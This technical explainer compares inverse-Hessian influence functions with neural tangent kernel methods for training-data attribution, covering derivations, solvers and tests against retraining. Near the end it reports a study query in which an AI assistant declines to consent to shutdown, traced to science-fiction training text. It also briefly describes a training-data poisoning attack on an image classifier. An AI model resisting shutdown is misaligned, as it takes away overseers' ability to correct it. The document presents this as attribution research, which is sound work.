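# Estimating Training-Data Influence: Neural Tangent Kernel Methods Compared with Inverse-Hessian Influence Functions

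## Measuring what one training example does to a prediction

Training data attribution assigns credit for a model's behaviour to individual examples in its training set. Engineers use it to find mislabelled or poisoned data and to decide what to keep in a dataset, and it also bears on what developers might owe the owners of the data. Many of its methods estimate how much a given prediction would change if one example had been left out of training. Two main approaches do this without retraining the model. The older one uses the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, while the newer one replaces the network with a simpler model, a kernel regression, and removes the example there.

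### One misread digit

Suppose a classifier trained on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, reads a 7 as a 1. Looking for 1s that resemble the misread 7 is a poor way to find the training images that caused the error. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a simple linear classifier to tell 1s from 7s and found that many of the images that hurt its prediction on a test 7 were also 7s. An oddly drawn 7 can shift the boundary between the two digits the wrong way.

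So the useful question is a counterfactual one: what would the classifier have done without this image? Write $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$ for a training image and its label, $\theta$ for the model's parameters, and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction on $z$ gets worse. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ examples:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta).$$

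Let $\hat\theta_{-i}$ be the parameters that the same procedure finds without $z_i$. The leave-one-out influence of $z_i$ on a test example is then

$$I(z_i,z_{\text{test}})=L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-i})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta).$$

A positive value means that removing the image raises the test loss, so the image was helping. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call such an example a proponent and one with negative influence an opponent. The opponents are the training images that may have led the model to misread the 7. Sign conventions differ between papers, which often causes confusion. Koh and Liang report the effect of giving an example more weight rather than removing it, so their values have the opposite sign.

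The idea is older than deep learning. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trace influence functions to Frank Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad. Hammoudeh and Lowd start the history of influence on single predictions with Cook's 1977 analysis of outliers in linear regression. A single outlier can move a least-squares line without limit. Hammoudeh and Lowd give an example with a few points on the line $y=2x$ and one stray point at $x=5$, $y=1.2$. Adding the stray point makes the least-squares line nearly perpendicular to the original, and the new line fits none of the points well.

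### Why brute force fails

One could find every influence value by leaving out each example in turn, which takes $n$ retrainings for $n$ examples. This is tedious but feasible for a small regression, and usually infeasible for a neural network, even one that trains unusually fast. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained a small image classifier in 17 seconds on one A100 GPU, using half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. At that speed, one run per photograph would take the GPU almost ten days, and leave-one-out runs would take longer because each uses nearly the whole dataset.

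One run per example would not be enough, because training starts from random weights and visits the data in random order. Two runs on identical data therefore end with different predictions, and this noise can easily hide the effect of a single missing example. For this reason, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the effect of one removal as an idealised target. Averaging over many random seeds reduces the noise but multiplies the number of training runs. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling attribution to large models, includes one such measurement on GPT2-small, a language model that is tiny by present standards. The experiment removed 50 sequences, one at a time, from a training set of 1,024 and repeated everything with 50 seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. Covering all 1,024 sequences would have taken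 51,250.

### Gradients, curvature and penalties

The average in the first formula above is the training loss. Both families of estimate start from the gradient of the loss on a single example, $\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta)$, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. If one example is removed, the remaining gradients no longer sum to zero, so the parameters move.

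How far they move depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss:

$$H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta^2L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where the curvature is high, a small move makes the remaining examples fit much worse, so removing an example shifts the parameters only slightly. Where it is low, they shift much further. Influence functions account for this by multiplying the removed example's gradient by $H^{-1}$. This inverse is hard to compute because a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and it may not even exist. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) starts from the observation that deep networks have directions in which the loss is flat. Zero curvature along a principal direction means that the Hessian has a zero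 eigenvalue, and a matrix with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse.

A ridge penalty makes the problem milder. It adds to the summed training loss a charge for moving away from a reference point, such as the initial parameters $\theta_0$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

The ridge penalty raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian of the summed loss by $\lambda$, which gives flat directions some curvature. Damping also adds a positive constant to the Hessian's diagonal, but only during the influence calculation, so it changes the estimate but, unlike the ridge penalty, not the trained model.

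### From a network to a kernel

The other route begins by simplifying the network. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the network's output on input $x$. Its first-order expansion around the initial parameters is the linearised model:

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is linear in the parameters but generally not in the input, so it can still fit curved patterns in the data. It amounts to linear regression with the entries of the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ as the features of $x$.

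A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns the inner product of their features, $k(x,x')=\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$, which one can read as a measure of similarity. Regression needs nothing else about the features. Put the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs into an $n\times n$ matrix $K$, and those between a new input $x$ and the training inputs into a vector $k(x)$. Kernel ridge regression then predicts

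$$f(x)=k(x)^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$

where $y$ holds the training labels. The prediction is a weighted sum of those labels, with one weight per training example, and this explains much of the appeal for attribution. It is also why removing an example here takes a short calculation in place of a new training run.

With the gradients of an actual network as the features, the result is the empirical neural tangent kernel:

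$$\hat\Theta_\theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

Its value is large when a training step on $x'$ also moves the output at $x$. One can compute it at initialisation or after training, and the two can differ a great deal. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) without qualification is the limit of this quantity at initialisation as the network's hidden layers become infinitely wide:

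$$\Theta(x,x')=\lim_{\text{width}\to\infty}\hat\Theta_{\theta_0}(x,x').$$

For some architectures, the limit has a simple form. *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) studies a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained, with input vectors of length one. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between two inputs, the kernel value is $c(\pi-\arccos c)/2\pi$. This equals $1/2$ for identical inputs, $1/6$ for inputs at 60 degrees and zero for perpendicular inputs. The formula doesn't depend on the trained weights or the labels.

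The loss gradient in an influence function is closely related to the output gradient in a tangent kernel. For the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$, the loss gradient is the output gradient times the error $f(x)-y$. The two methods differ in how they use these gradients and in the parameters at which they evaluate them.

### Why very wide networks behave like kernel regression

It may seem odd that a formula with no trained weights in it could predict what a trained network does. The argument, due to Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, starts from a fact about networks of any width. If the gradient-descent steps are very small, the outputs on the training inputs $X$ change at the rate

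$$\frac{d f_t(X)}{dt}=-\eta\,\hat\Theta_t(X,X)\,\nabla_{f}\mathcal{L},$$

with $\eta$ the learning rate and $\nabla_f\mathcal{L}$ the derivative of the total loss with respect to the outputs. For squared loss that derivative is just the vector of current errors. The empirical kernel therefore governs how an error on one example changes the output on every other. In an ordinary network this gives no shortcut, because $\hat\Theta_t$ is random at the start and changes as the parameters do.

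Jacot and colleagues proved that both complications vanish in the infinite-width limit, at least for fully connected networks with smooth activations. The kernel at initialisation no longer depends on the random draw, and it stays constant through training. Roughly, a wide layer's output is the sum of small contributions from very many units. Small changes in each unit add up to a large change in the output, so the network can fit its data while its gradients barely change. With a constant kernel and squared loss, the equation above is linear and can be solved on paper. Averaged over random initialisations, the fully trained network's prediction is $\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}y$, which is kernel regression with $\lambda=0$. Zhang and Zhang extended the correspondence to $\lambda>0$ for wide two-layer networks. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) says theorists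 took to this quickly because it turns a non-convex training problem into a convex one.

Real networks have finite width, so it matters how quickly they approach the linearised model as width grows. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that below a certain learning rate, the training path stays within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ of the linearised model's path. They also trained networks with three hidden layers for 131,072 steps and found that the relative change in the kernel shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\text{width}$, faster than their bound guarantees. That run used only 128 MNIST images, and fitting 128 images requires much less change in the weights than fitting 55,000.

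### Lazy training and feature learning

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave this behaviour its name. Training is lazy when the model stays close to its linearisation from the first step to the last. They argue that width is not really the cause. For squared loss, a sufficient condition for laziness is

$$\lVert f_{\theta_0}-y\rVert\,\frac{\lVert D^2f_{\theta_0}\rVert}{\lVert Df_{\theta_0}\rVert^2}\ll 1,$$

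where $Df$ and $D^2f$ are the first and second derivatives of the model with respect to its parameters. In words, the model can reach its targets before its gradients have had time to change. Multiply the output of almost any model by a large constant, keeping the initial output near zero, and the left-hand side falls towards zero. A small network can therefore be lazy. A very wide one need not be, if its output is an average over units and not the larger sum that the NTK theory assumes.

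The alternative is feature learning, in which the internal representation changes substantially during training and the tangent kernel changes with it. Chizat and colleagues show the difference on data they generated with a three-neuron network. A two-layer network trained from a small initialisation recovered the directions of those three neurons. When it started from a large initialisation, its weights hardly moved, and it reached nearly zero training loss but missed the three directions and did worse on new data. They also found that convolutional image classifiers performed worse when forced into the lazy regime.

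Most of the later argument about attribution depends on this point. In lazy training, one can hold the kernel fixed while removing an example. Under feature learning, the example also helps shape the kernel, so a calculation that holds the kernel fixed omits that part of its influence.

### Scoring an estimate

An estimator produces a list of values, one per training example, and the usual test compares the list with values from real retraining. Pearson's correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line. For estimates $a_i$ and actual values $b_i$ with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, it is

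$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the values, not the spacing between them. Both correlations depend on which examples are compared. In one experiment, Koh and Liang checked the 500 training points with the largest estimated influence, and Zhang and Zhang plotted the 40 most influential. *LoRIF* drew its 50 examples at random before computing any scores. A random sample is the harder test because most examples have effects that are small compared with the seed noise.

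Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a cheaper test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size, and train a model on each. Predict each model's output on a test example $z$ by adding up the influence scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in its subset. The score is the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between real and predicted outputs,

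$$\text{LDS}(\tau,z)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(z;\hat\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big),$$

averaged over test examples. Between 100 and 500 models are enough, however large the training set. The price is an assumption that influences add up, and Hammoudeh and Lowd cite evidence that related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate ones. For random subsets the assumption holds up surprisingly well. Ilyas and colleagues fitted purely additive predictors to 300,000 CIFAR-10 models, each of which had seen a random half of the data, and the predictions correlated above 0.99 with average outputs on new random halves. Still, LDS is a test on large random groups, and a good score there is only indirect evidence about the removal of one image.

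None of these measures checks the size of an estimate. Here are three invented influence values with two invented estimates of them.

| Training image | Actual influence | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.010 | 0.001 | −0.015 |
| Second | 0.020 | 0.002 | −0.005 |
| Third | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

Both estimates have Pearson and Spearman correlations of 1 with the actual values. Every value in Estimate A is a tenth of the actual one. Every value in Estimate B is too low by 0.025, which makes two helpful images appear harmful. LDS wouldn't detect either error. Because the subsets are all the same size, a constant error in every score shifts every prediction equally and doesn't change the ranking.

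Estimate A is good enough for someone who wants a shortlist of training images that may have caused the model to misread the 7. The size of the estimated effects matters when someone wants to know how many images they would have to remove to change the prediction. Ilyas and colleagues found that for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images was enough to make models misclassify the test image. An estimator with the same fault as estimate A would put that number far too high. Some methods are not designed to estimate size. Sindlinger and colleagues, for instance, scale gradients to unit length so that a few very large ones do not dominate the ranking.

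### Two positions

Some researchers keep the inverse Hessian and try to compute it more accurately. Hong (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, found that closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores in a controlled classification task. Wang and colleagues respond to doubts about influence functions by inverting the Hessian more accurately.

The other group uses a tangent kernel, where the effect of removing an example has a closed-form solution or a close approximation to one. Zhang and Zhang use the infinite-width NTK of a two-layer network, and Park and colleagues use the empirical NTK of trained networks.

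## The case for inverse-Hessian influence functions

The effect of slightly changing a training example's weight is easier to analyse than the effect of removing the example entirely, because calculus gives it directly. An influence function computes the effect of the small change and scales it up to estimate the effect of full removal.

### Deriving the estimate

Add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z_i$ to the training loss:

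$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}L(z_j,\theta)+\epsilon L(z_i,\theta).$$

With $\epsilon=0$ this is ordinary training. With $\epsilon=-1/n$ the extra term cancels the example's own share of the average, which amounts to removing it. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta L(z_j,\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

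This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero as well. The weight $\epsilon$ enters twice, once in front of the last term and once through the parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. Differentiating at $\epsilon=0$ therefore gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

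Multiplying this rate by $-1/n$ gives the estimated shift in the parameters when the example is gone:

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

The chain rule then turns the shift in the parameters into a change in the test loss:

$$I(z_i,z_{\text{test}})\approx\frac1n\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

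As before, a positive value marks a helpful example. Koh and Liang use the opposite sign and leave out the $1/n$, so they multiply their values by $-1/n$ before comparing them with the results of retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues use the same sign as here but also leave out the $1/n$, which does not change the ranking.

The simplest test case is a single number $\theta$ fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 4. Each loss has second derivative 1, so $H=1$. The gradient at the data point 10 is $4-10=-6$, so the formula predicts that removing this point moves the mean by $\tfrac14\times(-6)=-1.5$. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual change is $-2$.

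| Point removed | Actual change in the mean | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 3 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | −2.00 | −1.50 |

Every prediction is three quarters of the true value, because the formula uses the curvature of four data points when only three remain. The ranking is still perfect. For the mean of 55,000 numbers, the shortfall would be one part in 55,000. In other models, the gap between the effects of slightly reweighting a point and removing it entirely can stay large even when $n$ is large.

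### What has to hold

The derivation requires the training loss to have a single minimum and an invertible Hessian there. Koh and Liang ensure both by assuming that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Training must also reach the minimum, because the derivation starts from a gradient of zero. Finally, the change must be small enough for a linear approximation to hold from $\epsilon=0$ to $\epsilon=-1/n$.

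Logistic regression with a ridge penalty on the weights meets every condition except the last, which depends on the data. Neural networks usually violate the other conditions too. Their loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions, and, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, engineers rarely train them to convergence.

Logistic regression also makes it easy to see what each part of the formula does. Take the classifier that separates 1s from 7s, with labels $y=\pm1$ and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The estimate becomes

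$$\frac1n\,y\,y_{\text{test}}\;\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)\;\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\,\theta^\top x_{\text{test}})\;x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}x.$$

The factor $\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label for the training image. It is close to zero for an image the model classifies correctly with confidence, and large for an outlier. Without $H^{-1}$, the last factor would be the plain inner product of the two images. Pixel values are never negative, so neither is that product, and every 7 in the training set would appear to help with a test 7, including those that the formula with the inverse Hessian shows to be harmful.

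### Two ways to avoid the inverse

For a model with $p$ parameters, building and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations. But the formula only needs the product of the inverse and a vector, called the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP). Because $H$ is symmetric, one can compute $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ once for each test example and then take its inner product with the gradient of every training example.

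A solver approximates the IHVP using products of the form $Hv$, which take much less computation. The vector $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$. For one training example, software can compute $Hv$ in about the time an ordinary gradient takes, without storing $H$.

Conjugate gradient turns the inversion into a minimisation. The vector $t$ that minimises

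$$\tfrac12t^\top Ht-v^\top t$$

is the one for which $Ht=v$, so it equals $H^{-1}v$. The algorithm picks each new direction so that a step along it does not undo the earlier steps. In exact arithmetic it finishes in at most $p$ steps, and far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each step needs a pass through all $n$ training examples, however, and Wang and colleagues say that conjugate gradient tends to struggle when small random batches replace the full pass. Researchers therefore seldom use it on large networks.

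LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, works from random batches. It relies on the matrix version of a geometric series. For a number $a$ between 0 and 1,

$$\frac1a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\cdots,$$

and for a Hessian with eigenvalues in the same range one can build up $H^{-1}v$ by repeating

$$r_j=v+(I-\tilde H_j)\,r_{j-1},\qquad r_0=v,$$

where $\tilde H_j$ is the Hessian of one random example or a small batch. If the eigenvalues are too large, scaling the loss down brings them into range. With a single curvature of 0.5 and $v=1$, the values run 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards the correct answer, 2. With a curvature of 0.01 the correct answer is 100, and it takes about 460 steps to get within one per cent of it. Real networks have many directions of very low curvature, which is why LiSSA can need thousands of steps and careful tuning. It also has to start again for each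 new test example.

### The first tests against retraining

Koh and Liang first tested the formula where its assumptions hold. They trained logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, with 55,000 images, 7,840 parameters and a ridge penalty, and picked one misclassified test image. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, they retrained the model without that image and recorded the change in test loss. The conjugate gradient estimates closely matched the actual changes. LiSSA was also accurate with ten repeats of 5,000 steps. At one example per step, this took 50,000 Hessian-vector products, fewer than the 55,000 that conjugate gradient needs for a single pass through the training set. Even one repeat gave noisy estimates that were good enough to identify the most influential images.

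Their second test used a small convolutional network trained on a tenth of MNIST. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, estimated and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

That is a good result for a network that violates the assumptions, but the test was easy in several ways. The network had only 2,616 parameters, about a third as many as the logistic regression, because repeated retraining took a lot of computation. Each retraining run started from the already trained parameters and continued for 30,000 steps, so the network was less likely to reach a very different solution than if it had started from new random parameters. The test also covered only images with large estimated effects.

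Koh and Liang also tested the hinge loss, used in support vector machines, which is zero up to a point and then rises in a straight line, so it has no second derivative at that point. The formula greatly overestimated the influence of many images when they applied it to this loss directly. When they used a slightly rounded version of the loss for the influence calculation only, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining under the original loss was 0.95.

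### A Hessian that can always be inverted

Stopping training early does less harm to the ranking than one might expect. Suppose the average gradient at the final parameters is $g$ and not zero. A Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation, would then move the parameters even if nobody removed an example. Koh and Liang show that, for a small $\epsilon$, the step is approximately

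$$-H^{-1}g-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta).$$

The first term is the same for every training example. To first order, unfinished training therefore adds the same constant to each example's effect and does not change the ranking of the examples.

Negative eigenvalues are harder to deal with. Most recent work avoids them by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. For an example with network output $f$ and loss $\ell(f,y)$, the second derivative has two parts:

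$$\nabla_\theta^2L=J^\top\big(\nabla_f^2\ell\big)J+\sum_k\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial f_k}\nabla_\theta^2f_k,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ is the average of the first part alone. It ignores the second part, which contains the curvature of the network itself and is the source of any negative eigenvalues when $\ell$ is convex in the outputs. For squared loss the second part is proportional to the remaining errors, so it disappears if the network fits its training data exactly.

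The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ drops the Hessian term that contains second derivatives of the network's output, which amounts to linearising the network around its trained parameters. For squared loss and a single output, $G$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta f\,\nabla_\theta f^\top$, which uses the same output gradients as the empirical tangent kernel of the trained network. With damping $\lambda > 0$, $G+\lambda I$ always has an inverse.

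The replacement also changes the quantity that the formula estimates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, follow earlier work by Bae and others in calling the new target the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For squared loss, it is the solution of

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\tfrac12\big(f(x_j;\theta)-f(x_j;\theta^s)\big)^2+\epsilon L(z_i,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

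where $\theta^s$ are the parameters at which training stopped. One starts from the finished network and gives one example slightly more or less weight, while penalising any change in the other predictions or in the parameters. The response of this solution to $\epsilon$ is exactly $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta^s)$. So the damped formula has a precise meaning even for a network that never reached a minimum. But it describes a local adjustment to that network, and training again from scratch without the example may give a different answer.

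### Arnoldi iteration

Because LiSSA starts afresh for every test example, it is especially slow at computing the self-influence of each training example, which is the example's effect on its own loss. This requires a separate IHVP for every example in the dataset. High self-influence often indicates a mislabelled or unusual example.

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by doing the heavy computation once per model. The method starts with a random vector $v$ and repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian, giving $v, Hv, H^2v, \ldots$ Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the directions with the largest eigenvalues. Arnoldi iteration makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones by removing the parts that point along them. After about 200 rounds, this produces a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the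 largest ones of $H$. The method keeps the top directions, perhaps ten or a hundred, and projects every gradient onto them. Applying the inverse Hessian then only requires dividing each coordinate by its eigenvalue.

The method keeps the largest eigenvalues of $H$, which correspond to the smallest eigenvalues of $H^{-1}$. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that these directions have the least effect on the influence formula. Schioppa and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that the discarded directions are also the noisiest. If the Hessian estimate contains random error, the variance of the result along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is proportional to $1/\lambda_k^2$. They also tried to find the top directions of the inverse itself, but this worked less well.

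Their tests measured how useful the scores were, not how well they matched retraining. In one test, they mislabelled 20% of a set of MNIST images, trained an 800,000-parameter network on the whole set and ranked the images by self-influence. An average precision of 100 would mean that every mislabelled image ranked above every correctly labelled one.

| Method | Scoring time in seconds | Average precision |
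|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 steps | 4,900 | 95.0 |
| Arnoldi, 100 directions | 1.9 | 92.9 |
| Random projection of gradients, 100 directions | 1.9 | 93.9 |
| Gradient products over 10 checkpoints | 42 | 98.7 |

Arnoldi iteration needed several more minutes to set up, but it was still far faster than LiSSA. The last two methods use no curvature, yet both did slightly better than Arnoldi on this task. The inverse Hessian proved more useful in machine translation. When Schioppa and colleagues shuffled the translations of 256 sentence pairs out of 4,096, Arnoldi with 20 directions found them with an average precision of 54.4, against 28.0 for random projection. They also ranked 100 million German-English sentence pairs from a noisy web corpus by self-influence and trained a new model on the lowest tenth. It scored 30.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 28.6 for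 a model trained on the tenth selected using random projection and 17.8 for one trained on the whole corpus. The largest model they handled was an image classifier with 300 million parameters, which took 15 hours to set up.

### EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues scaled influence functions to models with 52 billion parameters by assuming a structure for the Gauss-Newton Hessian that makes it easy to invert. Their method, Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (EK-FAC), first treats the network's layers as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer.

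A layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs has $MP$ weights. Write $a$ for the layer's input vector and $\delta$ for the gradient with respect to its output before the nonlinearity. The gradient of the weights is the product $\delta a^\top$, so the layer's block of $G$ is the average of $aa^\top\otimes\delta\delta^\top$. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ builds a large matrix by multiplying every entry of one matrix by the whole of another. If $a$ and $\delta$ are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

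$$G_\ell\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad S=\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top].$$

To apply the inverse to a vector, one reshapes the vector into a $P\times M$ matrix $V$ and computes $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block has a trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have a million each.

The method so far is K-FAC, which dates from 2015 and came out of research on faster training. The eigenvalue correction keeps the eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$ but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient along its eigenvector, so that all $MP$ eigenvalues can vary independently. Damping is then easy to add, because one can rotate the vector into the eigenvector basis, divide each entry by its eigenvalue plus $\lambda$, and rotate back. To estimate the average squared gradients, Grosse and colleagues use labels drawn from the model's own predictions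 instead of the training labels. For a language model with the usual softmax output, the matrix being approximated is then the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

After this one-off fit, each new query needs only a few matrix multiplications. The drawback is that EK-FAC's assumptions introduce a bias that more computation can't remove, whereas LiSSA approaches the right answer as computation increases.

Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the PBRF because retraining would have taken too much compute. They measured the correlation over 500 training examples at a time, on small regression and image datasets and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and ran orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both did better than a plain inner product of gradients, so the curvature matters for predicting the PBRF. The comparison didn't test whether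 either estimate would match a model retrained from scratch.

EK-FAC can also agree less closely with an iterative solver than this comparison suggests. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) used conjugate gradient as the ground truth for a small language model with about 1.6 million parameters in its main layers. EK-FAC scored 0.612 against conjugate gradient, and 0.523 when it left out the attention layers, as Grosse and colleagues do.

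### Why start from the trained network

The best argument for influence functions is that they require little of the model's design. The derivation does not need a wide network, and the same formula covers logistic regression, convolutional networks and transformers, with any loss that has the necessary derivatives. One can also replace the test loss with any other differentiable quantity, such as the log-probability of a sentence.

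The formula also covers edits to the data. If $z_i'$ is an altered version of $z_i$, swapping one for the other shifts the parameters by approximately

$$-\frac1nH^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_i',\hat\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)\big).$$

Koh and Liang used influence functions to attack an image classifier that told dogs from fish. For each of 591 correctly classified test images, they looked for an invisible change to one training image that would make the retrained model misclassify the test image. They succeeded for 57% of the test images, and for all but one when they changed ten training images.

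Influence functions also evaluate gradients at the trained parameters, so their scores reflect what the model has learned. The infinite-width kernel is the same however training turned out. On the dog and fish images, Koh and Liang compared a support vector machine that works on raw pixels with a classifier built on Inception, a large pretrained image network. Both correctly identified one picture of a fish. In the support vector machine, a training image's influence on that prediction fell with its distance from the picture in pixel space, and nearby fish mostly helped while dogs mostly hurt. In the Inception model, distance mattered much less, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs that looked nothing like the fish.

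The method can also trace an error to its cause. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the children from the training data. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the learned coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

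These demonstrations are impressive, but none involves training a deep network end to end. The hospital model is a logistic regression, and only the top layer of the Inception model was trained, which makes it a logistic regression on fixed features. The demonstrations are good evidence for the formula on convex problems. For deep networks, the main evidence in Koh and Liang's paper is the correlation of 0.86.

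### Use on language models

For a large language model, the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP) is no longer the step that takes the most compute. Finding the most influential passages requires the gradient of every candidate passage, and computing these gradients for the whole training corpus would take as much compute as training the model did. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query vectors so that hundreds fit in memory at once, which let them compute each training gradient once and compare it with all of them. In most of their experiments, they searched at least 10 million sequences, a fraction of the corpus.

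One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant declines to consent to being shut down. In the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences mainly shared short phrases with the query, such as "continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Other queries showed the same shift from shared words to shared themes in larger models. Influence was also spread widely enough that no single training sequence would raise the log-probability of the answer by 1 for any of eight queries, so the answers did not appear to come from copying a handful of passages. A training sequence had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order from the query.

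These findings concern pretrained models, while the assistant in the conversation was a larger, fine-tuned one. Grosse and colleagues also set aside sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, although they did not know whether those scores were errors. Results on smaller models are less consistent. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports that EK-FAC performed poorly on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, though only 400 training examples were available to choose from. The paper also reports that repeating a run with the same settings sometimes changed the results.

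EK-FAC has since become a common research tool. *SocialHarmBench* (2025), a test of how models respond to socially harmful requests, uses it to trace harmful completions to training data. Libraries such as Kronfluence, Bergson and *dattri-LLM* (2026) provide code for this kind of work. Researchers also use influence scores to choose which fine-tuning examples to delete, repeat or rewrite, although *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of such changes.

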